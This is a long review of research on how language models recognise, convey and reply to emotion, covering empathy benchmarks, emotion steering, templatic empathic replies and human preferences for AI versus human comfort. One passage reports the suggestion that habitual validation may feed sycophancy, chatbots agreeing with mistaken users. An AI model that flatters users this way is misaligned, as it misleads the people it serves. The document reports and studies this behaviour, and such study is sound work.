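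Doubao's reply in Chinese asked whether it had felt as if "something was stuck in your chest". It also pointed out that her husband could remember a colleague's occasion but not her most important day. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then suggested ways to communicate with her husband and listed optional solutions. The researchers call this "solution-output mode" and found it in other models that were good at recognising emotions.

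GPT-5 almost certainly recognised the hurt, because she states it outright. Doubao's reply is better because it identifies what makes the evening so painful, which is that her husband can remember such dates. A reply that could have gone to anyone with a disappointing anniversary gives her little reason to think the model understood what she wrote.

It is harder to say whether the menu was a mistake. She doesn't ask a question, and she might have wanted comfort, or advice on what to tell him in the morning. A friend could start with comfort and find out which she wanted. FACET mostly tests single replies, so a model usually can't adjust to what she says next, and it risks losing points for length if it tries to offer both.

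The researchers' idea of a natural reply is also debatable. When a user describes hiding under the covers while their parents argue about divorce, Gemini offers "a hug, a tight hug", which the researchers compare to a close friend's instinctive reaction. Some people would find the offer comforting, but others would find it false coming from a program that can't hug anyone.

### The influence of the judge and the instructions

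Gemini is instructed to mark down stock phrases such as "I understand how you feel", written-style phrasing such as "First, second", and replies with more than three suggestions. The researchers report that models that relied on stock phrases received lower ratings, and suggest that users see such repetition as inauthentic. The ratings can't show what users think, because Gemini was following instructions to mark those phrases down. Psychologists wrote the criteria, so the preferences are informed, but users might not share them.

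A judge with different priorities might well have ranked the models differently. In EQ-Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares replies in difficult role-plays, using criteria that include practical skill, depth of insight and whether the reply challenges the person when the scene calls for it. EQ-Bench lists warmth and how human the replies sound separately and leaves them out of the Elo score, whereas naturalness is one of FACET's five dialogue tasks. Naturalness is also the task on which GPT-5 trails Kimi-K2 by the most, by 736 points in English and 541 in Chinese, and on which Gemini agreed least with the experts.

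There is no obvious sign that Gemini favoured its own replies. It gave itself 567 for helping people cope in English, the lowest rating of any model on any task. GPT-5 came second on that task with 1,474, behind Kimi-K2 and well ahead of DeepSeek-R1, which came third with 1,231. A habit of offering solutions is presumably less of a handicap when the task is to offer a way of coping. GPT-5's high rating in English doesn't fit a general failure to respond to emotion, but its rating for the same task in Chinese was only 870.

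Model judges can match people's preferences quite well. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), 150 people compared pairs of conversations about someone's troubles. The ranking based on their choices correlated at 0.85 with the model judges' ranking. *HEART* (2026), a test of emotional support developed by Hippocratic AI and three American universities, found that people agreed with model judges on 78.7% of comparisons and with each other on 79.5%. When people had no clear favourite, their agreement with the models fell to 61.3%, and the models were more likely to prefer warm but generic replies. FACET's instructions push Gemini away from such replies, which may correct this bias or overcorrect it.

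*HEART* also ranked GPT-5 and Kimi-K2, but in the reverse order. GPT-5 came first of 16 models with a rating of 1,612, and Kimi-K2 came fifth with 1,553. By the Elo formula, GPT-5 would win about 58% of comparisons between them. Both rated higher than the best of three human replies to each conversation, which rated 1,510. Hippocratic AI's own model came second, so the company's ranking deserves some caution, but it has no obvious stake in whether GPT-5 beats Kimi-K2.

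*HEART* told every model to reply as a supportive listener, acknowledge the person's feelings and write only one to three sentences, which leaves little room to list solutions. FACET allowed replies long enough to be penalised for their length, and the researchers counted bullet points as a measure of style. GPT-5 may therefore be able to write good supportive replies but default to a less supportive style. The tests also used different conversations, judges and criteria, so the instruction may not fully explain the difference in results. Giving both models FACET's messages with and without *HEART*'s instruction would show how much the instruction matters.

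The FACET paper suggests that preference training may cause formulaic replies, because it rewards wording that sounds empathic rather than a real grasp of the person's situation. The study didn't test this, and its nine models are all finished products with many differences in data, size and training. The paper also credits fine-tuning for Kimi-K2's better replies, so at most its explanation is that some kinds of training produce formulaic replies and others don't. Testing this would require comparing versions of the same model from before and after preference training, as researchers have done for stories.

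Newer models also show a gap between recognising emotions and replying to them. For AttuneBench, Lubrano and colleagues also had their eleven models write a reply at each point in the conversations, and Mistral Large, one of the eleven, scored the replies. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.84 out of 1, and Qwen 2.5 72B scored much lower, at 0.69. The reply scores correlated only weakly with the other measures, with no correlation above 0.25. This may be partly because the models' scores for naming emotions were too similar to predict much else.

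Even understanding what someone wants involved more than one skill. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at predicting which reply a person would prefer, but it came last on yes-or-no questions about how the person wanted the chatbot to behave. It scored 77% on those questions, while Mistral Large came first with 83%.

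## Writing in an emotion on request

A model that writes bland replies may be unable to express strong emotion, or it may express it only when asked. A better prompt can fix only the second problem. One way to tell which problem a model has is to ask it to write in a particular emotion and see what emotion readers perceive.

In *Disentangling Emotion Understanding and Generation in Large Language Models*, Jafari, Lefever and Hoste (2026) did this with five models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B.

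### Removing an emotion and putting it back

The experiment starts with 965 clips of YouTubers reviewing books, films and other things, which Du, Labat and colleagues collected in *UniC*. Each clip lasts about ten seconds. Annotators gave each transcript one of seven labels: disappointment, disgust, confusion, neutral, contentment, joy or surprise.

Jafari and colleagues then took each transcript through three steps:

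1. The model receives the transcript and its label, and removes every expression of emotion while changing as little else as possible.
2. The model receives the neutral version and adds the original emotion back, again with as few changes as possible and without naming the emotion.
3. Five people read the result and each choose one of the seven labels. The most common choice counts as the emotion the text conveys.

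People judged 277 of these rewritten texts from each model, or 1,385 in total.

In one clip labelled contentment, a reviewer describes a novel about a woman who kills and eats her ex-lovers, and adds "trust me this is a good book". GPT-4.1 cut the recommendation, then restored the contentment by calling the book "fascinating" and its world unnerving "in a strangely satisfying way". Two of the five readers chose contentment, and one each chose joy, surprise and neutral. In another clip, about preferring light-hearted stories, GPT-4.1 added "a gentle smile" and "a comforting warmth". All five readers called the result neutral, perhaps because the added words describe the stories rather than the speaker's mood.

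The rewritten review of the cannibal novel sounds more like a book's back cover than someone talking to a camera. The experiment measures only whether readers perceive the right emotion, so a stilted text can still receive a perfect score.

The models didn't always remove the original emotion. Readers checked 84 neutralised texts from each model and found 76 of Llama 3.3 70B's neutral, but only 54 of GPT-4.1's. Nine of GPT-4.1's texts still sounded confused, which Jafari and colleagues say inflated its results for confusion.

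### What the four scores measure

Each score compares two labels for the same text. The last column gives the macro-F1 for GPT-4.1, which ranked first or second among the five models on every score.

| Score | Labels compared | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition in original speech | The model's label for the transcript and the UniC annotators' label | 0.49 |
| Recognition in rewritten text | The model's label for its own rewritten text and the readers' label | 0.74 |
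| Generation | The emotion the model had to convey and the readers' label | 0.72 |
| Consistency | The emotion the model had to convey and its own label for the result | 0.77 |

GPT-4.1 seems better at conveying emotions than at recognising them, but the two tasks aren't equally hard. Emotion in natural speech is often subtle, while a model asked to add emotion to a text tends to make that emotion explicit. When GPT-4.1 labelled its own rewritten texts instead of the original speech, its recognition score rose from 0.49 to 0.74. The other four models also improved, by 0.17 to 0.28.

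The labels for the original speech are also less reliable. Of the 965 clips, 811 have a label from only one of the three UniC annotators. When all three labelled the same transcripts, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.47. Some of GPT-4.1's answers counted as mistakes on the original speech are probably reasonable readings.

GPT-4.1's success varied between emotions. Readers perceived disappointment in 88% of the texts meant to convey it (53 of 60), joy in 78%, and contentment in only 47% (32 of 68). Many errors were mix-ups of contentment with joy or neutral. Contentment is a mild emotion, so a few added words can easily be too weak to notice or strong enough to read as joy.

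Of the 277 texts, 66 were meant to be neutral. Readers perceived the intended emotion in 149 of the other 211, or 71%, compared with about 14% for guessing among seven labels. GPT-4.1 can clearly express emotion in writing when asked. Nobody gave people the same rewriting task, so it is unknown whether 71% is good by human standards.

### Partial credit for near misses

Macro-F1 penalises joy for contentment as heavily as joy for disgust. Jafari and colleagues therefore also used graded scoring, in which each possible mix-up has a cost between 0 and 1. They first set the costs by hand, then calculated a second set from SentiVAE, a system that represents the sentiment of a word as a vector of three numbers. For two emotions with vectors **u** and **v**,

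cost = 1 − cos(**u**, **v**),

rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, so similar emotions have a low cost. A model's score is in effect 1 minus its average cost.

Suppose a model gets nine out of ten texts right. If the tenth expresses joy instead of contentment, with a penalty of 0.1, the score is 0.99. If it expresses joy instead of disgust, with a penalty of 0.9, the score is 0.91. Plain accuracy would be 0.9 in both cases.

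Graded scoring makes sense for emotions that overlap, but it makes the results look better than they are. With the calculated penalties, GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 for generation, although readers perceived an emotion other than the intended one in about a quarter of its texts. With the hand-set penalties, it scored 0.88. All five models scored between 0.93 and 0.96 with the calculated penalties, so any comparison between them depends on small differences.

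### Is writing a separate skill from recognition?

The paper's main claim is that conveying emotion is a distinct ability, which recognition tests can't measure. With the calculated costs, the generation score had an average correlation of 73% with the other three scores, which averaged 95% with each other.

These figures come from only five models, so an observed correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.98. Leaving out GPT-4o-mini alone raises the 73% to about 85%. The gap also depends on the scoring method. With macro-F1, the averages are 89% and 97%.

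The way the scores are built also favours the claim. Generation is the only one of the four scores that doesn't involve the model's own label for a text. A model that is good at labelling will do well on the other three, two of which use exactly the same labels. Those three scores would therefore correlate strongly with each other whatever the relationship between recognising and conveying emotion.

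GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B were the two best models at both recognising emotion in the original speech and conveying it. The other three ranked in reverse order on the two tasks, with GPT-4o-mini the best of them at recognising emotion and the worst at conveying it. Recognising emotion and writing in it may well be separate skills, as the FACET results for replies also suggest, but this experiment adds little evidence for that.

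### Do models express emotion the way people do?

Readers can recognise the intended emotion in a text even if a person would not have written it that way. In *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, Alsadhan (2026) had six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, write tweets that conveyed one of ten emotions or tones, such as fear, trust or sarcasm. A classifier trained on human texts scored an F1 of 0.77 on other human texts but only 0.18 on the models' tweets. A classifier trained on the models' tweets scored 0.77 on other tweets by models and 0.21 on human texts. The models' tweets therefore contained consistent cues for each emotion, but these cues differed from those in the human texts.

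The instructions probably caused part of this difference. Alsadhan told the models not to use the name of the emotion or any direct synonym, while the human writers had no such restriction. A classifier that relied on words like "scared" would do badly on tweets without them. The study did not test human readers, who might have recognised the emotions easily.

Examples in the prompt can also make a large difference. In *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts* (2026), a prompt with one human-written example per emotion led to an emotion score of 0.785. The score was 0.605 with examples written by a language model and 0.533 with examples from MELD, a collection of television dialogue. A weak result from one prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model can't express an emotion.

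Models can also write in an emotion specified only by numbers. Ishikawa and Yoshino (2025), in *AI with Emotions*, gave nine models valence and arousal values between −1 and 1 and asked them to answer questions in that emotional state, such as how they felt about unpredictable weather. A separate classifier estimated the emotion in each answer, and its estimates broadly followed the requested values for all nine models. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B did best. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than Llama 3 8B, a small model, so Ishikawa and Yoshino suggest that training may matter more than size.

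### Simulated sadness and anxiety

In June 2026, Magdalena Wekenborg and colleagues published *Large language models as models of human psychopathology* in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The study applied requested emotion to psychiatry. The team hopes that researchers could use models in a simulated emotional state for early tests of therapies, somewhat as they use laboratory animals to test drugs.

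According to TU Dresden's announcement *Advancing research on the human mind* (2026), a team used standard prompts to induce anxiety, fear, anger, disgust, sadness, worry and stress in six models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama. The models then rated their own states, on a scale from 0 to 100 according to WBRZ's *FRIDAY HEALTH REPORT* (2026). The prompts raised the ratings in most models, and instructions for a breathing exercise lowered them again. After a sadness prompt, a model also completed sentences more negatively, as people with depression tend to do.

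Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, had already found that traumatic stories raised GPT-4's reported anxiety and that mindfulness exercises partly reversed the rise. The new study extended this work to more models and emotions.

Only the sentence completions show whether the induced state changed what a model wrote, because the self-ratings are numbers. In an interview for Nautilus' *Does Your Chatbot Need a Therapist?* (2026), Wekenborg said that the team hadn't gone on to chat with the models to see how they talked.

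Héctor Aceituno Cea, a neurosurgeon not involved in the study, called it well executed in Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions* (2026). He noted that a neutral exercise lowered the ratings much less than the breathing exercise did, so the drop didn't come merely from continuing the conversation. But he pointed out that the team measured the sentence-completion effect in only one model, and that sadness, anger and disgust stayed above their starting levels after the breathing exercise. He considered five runs per condition too few for some of the most striking percentages.

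Aceituno Cea's more basic objection is that psychologists designed the rating scales for people who can report what they feel, whereas a model follows the script its context suggests. GPT-4 had also helped draft the prompts. Alba María Mármol Romero, an AI researcher at the University of Jaén, added that small changes in wording can completely change a model's answers and that models tend to infer what the tester wants.

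Wekenborg accepts that the models may have recognised the experiment and played along. That would be a serious problem for learning about depression from them. It matters much less for whether models can express sadness, because playing along with a request is the ability in question.

### What models express without being asked

Researchers can also make a model's writing more emotional without asking for it in the prompt. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) ran emotion-labeled Reddit comments through a version of Llama 3 8B and recorded its internal activity. For each emotion, they took the average activity for comments with that label and subtracted the average for comments in the other categories. They then added a multiple of this difference to the model's activity while it wrote.

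In over 7,000 ratings, 190 people judged how emotional and comprehensible the resulting texts were. At moderate strength, the method reliably intensified most of the emotions and kept the text easy to understand. With other factors set aside, steering strength explained 62% of the variation in ratings for disgust and 54% for fear, but only 4% for surprise. The model could evidently write with more disgust and fear than it normally did.

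Some models express strong emotion by default. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave nine models tasks such as impossible number puzzles and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. More than 70% of eight-turn conversations with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, reached a rating of 5 or higher, compared with less than 1% for models from other developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In one reply, Gemma apologised for its "absolutely abysmal performance". Google's Gemini models also expressed distress, though less extremely.

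To find out where the difference came from, Soligo and colleagues compared Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models from before and after post-training. They gave each model the opening of a reply and had it write the rest. Before post-training, the three families' continuations showed broadly similar amounts of frustration. Post-training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo. When the opening was neutral, 6% of the post-trained Gemma's continuations showed high frustration, compared with 2% before post-training and none for the post-trained Qwen and OLMo.

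Soligo and colleagues then trained Gemma on 280 pairs of replies to number puzzles, with the calm reply in each pair marked as better. The share of highly frustrated replies across their tests fell from 35% to 0.3%, even on other kinds of question, and Gemma's scores on an emotion benchmark did not fall. So a little preference training can change how much emotion a model shows by default without making it worse at recognising emotions. Similar training could be one reason emotion is muted in models' story continuations.

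## The common pattern in models' empathic replies

When someone tells a chatbot about a problem, the reply usually restates the problem, reassures them that their feelings make sense and then offers advice. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, by Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, measures how regular this pattern is. It compares 3,265 replies from six models with 1,290 from people, all responding to Reddit posts.

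In Study 1, three models (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5) replied to 101 posts about relationships, family, work, travel and mental health. The human replies came from 27 freelancers with degrees in psychology or a related subject. In Study 2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B replied to 1,000 other posts. The human reply to each of these posts was the most upvoted Reddit comment of at least 100 words.

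### Ten tactics

The researchers divided each reply into phrases and labelled the phrases with ten tactics. The examples below are invented replies to a woman who has been paying her brother's rent.

| Tactic | Letter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | P | "You've been paying his rent since March." |
| Validation | V | "Anyone would be worn out by that." |
| Emotional expression | X | "I'm so sorry." |
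| Empowerment | E | "You've been a very good sister." |
| Reappraisal | R | "His debts aren't your fault." |
| Advice | A | "Tell him how much you can afford." |
| Information | I | "Many landlords accept payment plans." |
| Self-disclosure | | "I had the same trouble with my cousin." |
| Assistance | | "I can help you work out a budget." |
| Questioning | | "How long has he been out of work?" |

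Three annotators labelled 100 of the Study 1 replies with good agreement (alpha 0.78), and one of them labelled the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling in Study 2. When the researchers tested it on the Study 1 replies, its average F1 against the human labels was 0.70, but it scored only 0.59 for validation and 0.45 for reappraisal.

In Study 1, people and models used about the same number of different tactics per reply, an average of 5.1 to 5.5, but the models used nearly the same ones every time. Depending on the model, 97% to 100% of replies contained paraphrasing, 90% to 96% validation and 89% to 99% advice. People also paraphrased and gave advice in about nine out of ten replies, but they used a wider range of tactics.

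The clearest difference was in self-disclosure. None of the Study 1 models claimed a similar experience, while people shared one in 17% of their replies, and the Reddit commenters in Study 2 did so in 68% of theirs. It is reasonable for models not to do this, because an invented experience would deceive the reader, but it leaves them without one of the most common ways people console each other.

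### The template as a formula

To describe the order of the tactics, Gueorguieva and colleagues used regular expressions, a notation that programmers use to search for patterns in text. They wrote each reply as a string of letters, counting consecutive phrases with the same tactic as one. The usual opening is

`X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`

Square brackets mean "any of these letters", a plus sign means "one or more times", and a question mark means "once or not at all". A matching reply may start with an emotional expression. It then paraphrases and validates in any order, may add one emotional expression or one statement of encouragement, and goes on to advice, information and more paraphrasing.

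Suppose a model writes to the woman with the brother: "You've been paying his rent since March. Anyone would be worn out by that, and now he has asked for more. You've been a very good sister. Tell him how much you can afford. Many landlords accept payment plans, so he should call his this week." This reply is coded P V P E A I A. The formula allows a reply to start without an emotional expression, as this one does. `[PV]+` matches P V P, `[XE]?` matches E, and `[AIP]+` matches A I A, so the formula covers the whole reply.

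If the reply had started with the cousin, it wouldn't have matched at all, because the pattern has to begin at the first letter. If it had ended with "His debts aren't your fault", the pattern would have covered seven of the reply's eight letters.

The opening is easy to match. A reply that restates the problem in one sentence and gives advice in the next is coded P A, and that is enough. The longer template is more demanding:

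`X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+`

After the opening, the template returns to comfort, then to advice, and then repeats both. A shorter reply that ends partway through the template also counts as a match, as long as the template covers everything in the reply. The invented reply qualifies for this reason.

| Writer | Replies that match the opening | Replies that match the longer template | Average share of a matching reply that the longer template covers |
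|---|---|---|---|
| People with psychology degrees (Study 1) | 61% | 40% | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 83% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| Reddit commenters (Study 2) | 12% | 6% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3 32B | 62% | 60% | 81% |

The researchers worked out the template from the Study 1 replies, so it was bound to fit them well. Study 2 is the better test because it used new posts and new models. The longer template matched 60% to 83% of those models' replies. Mistakes in Claude's labelling may explain part of the drop, since one wrong letter can break a match. Qwen changed the most between versions, from 90% to 60%. The six models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may have moved further from the template.

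### How fair is the comparison with people?

The 6% figure for Reddit commenters overstates how much people differ from the models. Nobody asked the commenters to be empathic, and readers may upvote a comment for a good story or blunt advice. Many commenters also wrote about their own lives, which the template doesn't include. The 40% from Study 1 is a fairer comparison, because those writers were trying to give the best empathic reply they could. Some of them may have secretly used AI, which would make people look more like the models than they are.

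Even in Study 1, the instructions differed. People were asked to write as a close friend of the person, at any length, while the models were asked to write as a peer supporter, in 100 to 150 words. A close friend is more likely to offer practical help or bring up a shared experience, so some of the difference in tactics may come from the assigned role.

The word limit probably matters less. GPT-4 Turbo did not keep to it and averaged 234 words, the same as the human writers, but its replies matched the template about as often as those of Llama 3.1, which averaged 147 words.

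The study also compares individual models with groups of people. One person answering 101 strangers in a row might fall into a routine too, and pooling the replies of 27 writers would hide it. But six models from three developers largely fell into the same routine, which six people would be unlikely to do.

### Higher ratings for the models' replies

In Study 1, another 500 people rated the replies' empathy from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. The models' replies averaged between 4.14 and 4.20, and those from the people with psychology degrees averaged 3.71.

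Other researchers have repeatedly found the same. Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues reviewed this literature in *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), and according to Gueorguieva and colleagues, all 19 effects they compared favoured AI. The average lead was moderate, at about half a standard deviation. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI reply would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time.

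The result also holds when the human replies come from trained crisis responders. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, had 556 people compare AI replies with selected human ones, and the AI replies came across as more compassionate.

The psychologist Mark Thornton offers an explanation in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. When hundreds of people guess an animal's weight, the average is closer than most individual guesses because the errors cancel out. Thornton argues that a language model does something similar with the consoling messages in its training data, and so loses the clumsy remarks that spoil many human attempts.

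If Thornton is right, averaging could make the replies both well liked and similar, because it also removes what is personal about each message. But its effects are hard to separate from those of post-training, which may also reward a standard way of consoling people.

*Empathy on Demand*, the study of support for people who had suffered verbal harassment, also found that models' messages received high ratings that varied little. GPT-4o rated 3,652 support messages from 1 to 7 on how well they validated the person's feelings. The models' messages averaged 5.9 with a standard deviation of 0.35, while those from lay people and mental health professionals averaged about 2.5 with a standard deviation of about 1.5. A GPT-4o judge may favour writing like its own, but 431 people who imagined receiving the messages also preferred GPT-4o's. They rated its messages 5.25 for validation, compared with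 4.38 for lay people's and 4.07 for professionals'.

### Is a well-liked template shallow?

The models' replies are formulaic, which is one of the faults that make up shallow affect. They don't seem muted, given their empathy ratings. It is harder to tell whether they fit the person's situation, because the template describes only the order of the tactics, and two replies coded P V A can contain quite different observations and advice. Counsellors also follow an order when they learn to listen and reflect before they advise, and that order doesn't make their replies shallow if they have listened well.

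One of GPT-4 Turbo's replies starts out specific and then becomes generic. It responds to a post by someone who was flying into rages over a computer game and hurting themselves. The reply names the rage and the self-harm and expresses concern, then gives six numbered suggestions: time limits, breathing exercises, physical activity, positive self-talk, talking to someone and seeing a therapist.

The suggestions are sensible, but apart from the time limits on gaming, they could apply to almost anyone with a temper. GPT-5's lists of solutions on FACET had the same weakness. Neither the template nor the empathy ratings can directly measure how generic a reply is. A better test would swap replies between people with similar problems and check whether they noticed.

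The models also asked questions in only 1% to 11% of their replies in Study 1, so they usually gave advice without finding out whether the person wanted any. This may be partly because they were prompted to write a single complete reply.

Validating nearly everyone is risky because some people are upset after misunderstanding a friend, or are angry with someone who has done nothing wrong. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that a habit of validating could contribute to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree even with users who are mistaken. They didn't test this, and a reply can validate a feeling without endorsing the belief behind it. But a reader who notices only the reply's warmth may rate it highly whether or not it endorses the belief.

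### The effect of an AI label

The raters in Study 1 didn't know which replies came from AI. People who do know usually think less of the reply. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. The researchers gave people AI-written replies and told some of them that a human had written the reply. Those people found it more empathic than the others did.

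Believing that AI was even partly involved can lower readers' empathy ratings. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, told some readers that a piece of medical advice came from a human, others that it came from AI, and others that it came from a human working with AI. Readers who believed a human alone had written the advice rated it as more empathic than either of the other groups did, by about a quarter of a standard deviation in each case.

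The label usually has a smaller effect than the text itself. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, separated the two effects by giving people relationship advice with either a true or a false label. The table shows the average ratings of overall quality from their first experiment, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
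|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 4.13 | 3.91 |

In everyday life, readers usually know whether a reply came from an AI or a human. When they know, GPT-4's replies score 3.91 and human replies score 3.64, so a little over half of GPT-4's lead remains.

Festor and colleagues report no significant effect of the label in this experiment, but the p-value for overall quality was 0.038, which would count as significant at psychology's usual threshold of 0.05. They used a stricter one. In a second experiment, they displayed the label on every page, and advice labelled as human scored 3.91 for quality, compared with 3.60 for advice labelled as AI. The two experiments suggest a small penalty for the AI label that grows when the label is harder to miss.

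The choice of texts may have affected these results. The researchers started with a set of texts whose writers had been told to sound human, then used the 50 human and 50 AI texts that earlier readers had found most human-sounding. These texts are therefore not typical of either group.

GPT-4's advice had no advantage on one measure, which was whether its author seemed to have had similar emotions or experiences. This is close to self-disclosure, the tactic the models in Study 1 never used. In the second experiment, people also rated the advice lower on this measure when they believed it came from AI.

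### Choosing a human anyway

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, ran four studies to test whether people who prefer AI's replies also choose AI when they want comfort. In the first three, participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. They then picked from one of two decks of cards, accurately labelled "HUMAN" and "AI", and rated the reply they received.

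In the fourth study, participants described six of their own experiences and chose whether a human or an AI would reply to each. They later received replies to up to two of these experiences, one from each source they had chosen.

| Study | Participants | Human replies | Human chosen | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 online participants | Five student research assistants | 57% | 0.89 |
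| 2 | 196 students | Five student research assistants | 58% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 students | Selected for quality, some by crisis responders | 62% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 online participants | Other online participants | 58% | 0.26 |

Raters used a seven-point scale to judge overall quality in Study 1 and empathy in the other studies. The difference between Studies 2 and 3 suggests that AI's lead depends heavily on who writes the human replies. Its lead over student assistants was more than four times its lead over selected writers, although the situations also differed.

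Wenger and colleagues call this pattern the AI empathy choice paradox. Participants consistently preferred humans, but the preference was modest compared with the 50% expected from someone with no preference. In Studies 1 and 4, about a quarter of participants chose AI for most situations. Some participants may have switched between the decks out of curiosity, which would make their preference look weaker than it was.

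People may choose a human because a person has to make an effort to care. Participants found a reply more empathic when they thought it had taken more effort, and this link was stronger for human replies in two of the three studies that measured perceived effort for each reply. But they also thought the AI replies had taken more effort than the human ones. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Wenger said it was unclear whether people really perceived effort or answered as if the AI were a person. Cameron suggested that people might accept a less skilful reply from someone who knows them well. None of the four studies tested this, because all the human replies came from strangers.

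The ratings are also limited because participants rated an AI reply only after choosing AI, so they don't show what participants would have thought of AI when they wanted a human. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, addressed this by asking people whom they wanted to talk to and then assigning them a partner at random. Participants had a five-minute text conversation about an emotional experience, with either another participant or a model, and knew which. The model was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

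People who had chosen AI and got it rated the conversation as more empathic, enjoyable and satisfying than those who talked to a human. Among people who had wanted a human, AI scored higher only for satisfaction. A language model rated the AI's messages as equally empathic in both groups, so the difference seems to come from what people wanted. The AI advantage in Wenger and colleagues' ratings may therefore apply mainly to people who are open to AI.

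However, 70% of Shi and colleagues' participants initially preferred AI in the first of these experiments, and 63% did in the second. Their alternative was a live conversation with a stranger, and those who chose AI expected a human to be much more judgmental. In Wenger and colleagues' studies, participants who chose a human would receive only a single written reply. Preferences evidently depend on who the human is and how exposed people would feel.

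### One reply and hundreds

Each rater in Study 1 saw four to eight replies, some by models and some by people, which is probably too few to notice the template. But someone who confides in a chatbot every evening may find that "it's understandable that you feel this way" sounds automatic by the fiftieth time, even if it is true.

Gueorguieva and colleagues expect users to notice the pattern after repeated use, but they didn't test this. They point out that a chatbot with a memory of earlier conversations might adapt to the user and stop following the template. Most other studies can't show whether users come to notice the pattern either. APS Observer's *Teaching* column notes that much of the research in Ong and colleagues' review was short term.

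The best evidence on repeated use comes from a 28-day study that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Before and after the study, they asked participants whether they would choose AI to discuss personal issues, and whether they would choose a human. The share who would choose AI rose from 25% to 32%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82% to 77%. The share choosing AI rose from 32% to 43% among people assigned to discuss personal topics, but hardly changed among those assigned impersonal topics.

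People whose conversations contained more validation were more likely to choose AI at the end, even after the researchers accounted for their initial preference. Repetition therefore doesn't seem to have quickly made the replies unwelcome, since that should have reduced the preference for AI. The causation could also run the other way, since people warming to a chatbot may tell it more about their feelings and so receive more validation. The researchers also didn't ask whether the replies had begun to sound the same, and a month may be too short for people to tire of them.

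## Training stages and the loss of intense emotion in stories

A chatbot's muted or formulaic writing could come from the text it learned from or from the later training that made it an assistant, and it's impossible to tell which from its output alone. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by testing OLMo 32B at four points in its training, using the checkpoints (saved copies of the model) that its developers published after each stage.

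### One model at four stages

The earliest checkpoint is the base model, which had only been through pretraining. The other three come after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, respectively. All four have the same architecture, size and pretraining, so differences in their writing must come from post-training or from the prompt.

The checkpoints continued 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from Tell Me a Story and 100 from the self-publishing site StoryStar. The Tell Me a Story pieces were written by 28 recruited writers from prompts in workshops. The researchers cut each story at four points, between 40% and 90% of the way through, and had each checkpoint write five continuations from each point. They compared these continuations with the author's own ending.

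A classifier then gave every sentence one of the 28 labels from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled by emotion. Li and colleagues focused on two groups of labels that narrative theories treat as sources of tension. "Conflict" covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust, and "surprise and curiosity" also includes confusion and realisation. They use the term "high-arousal" loosely for these emotions, since the groups include mild annoyance but leave out terror and grief.

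The base model received only the story so far, while the other checkpoints were also told to act as a fiction writer, keep the same tone and finish in about a given number of words. Any change between the base model and the fine-tuned one could therefore come from the training or from the instructions.

The researchers estimated the instruction's effect by adding it to the base model's prompt as plain text. For *New Yorker* stories, the share of conflict, surprise and curiosity fell from 79.0% to 68.9%, while the fine-tuned model's share was 36.5%. The instruction alone accounts for roughly 10 points of the 42-point drop. It made almost no difference in the other two collections. This control is imperfect because a base model hasn't learned to follow instructions. The later checkpoints all received the same prompt, so comparisons between them don't have this problem.

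### Emotion at each stage

The table shows the share of sentences with each kind of label in the *New Yorker* continuations.

| Writer | Conflict | Surprise and curiosity | Both together | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 20.0% | 21.0% | 41.0% | 28.7% |
| Base model | 46.7% | 32.5% | 79.2% | 13.2% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 10.6% | 26.0% | 36.6% | 35.0% |
| After preference training | 8.4% | 13.6% | 22.0% | 43.1% |
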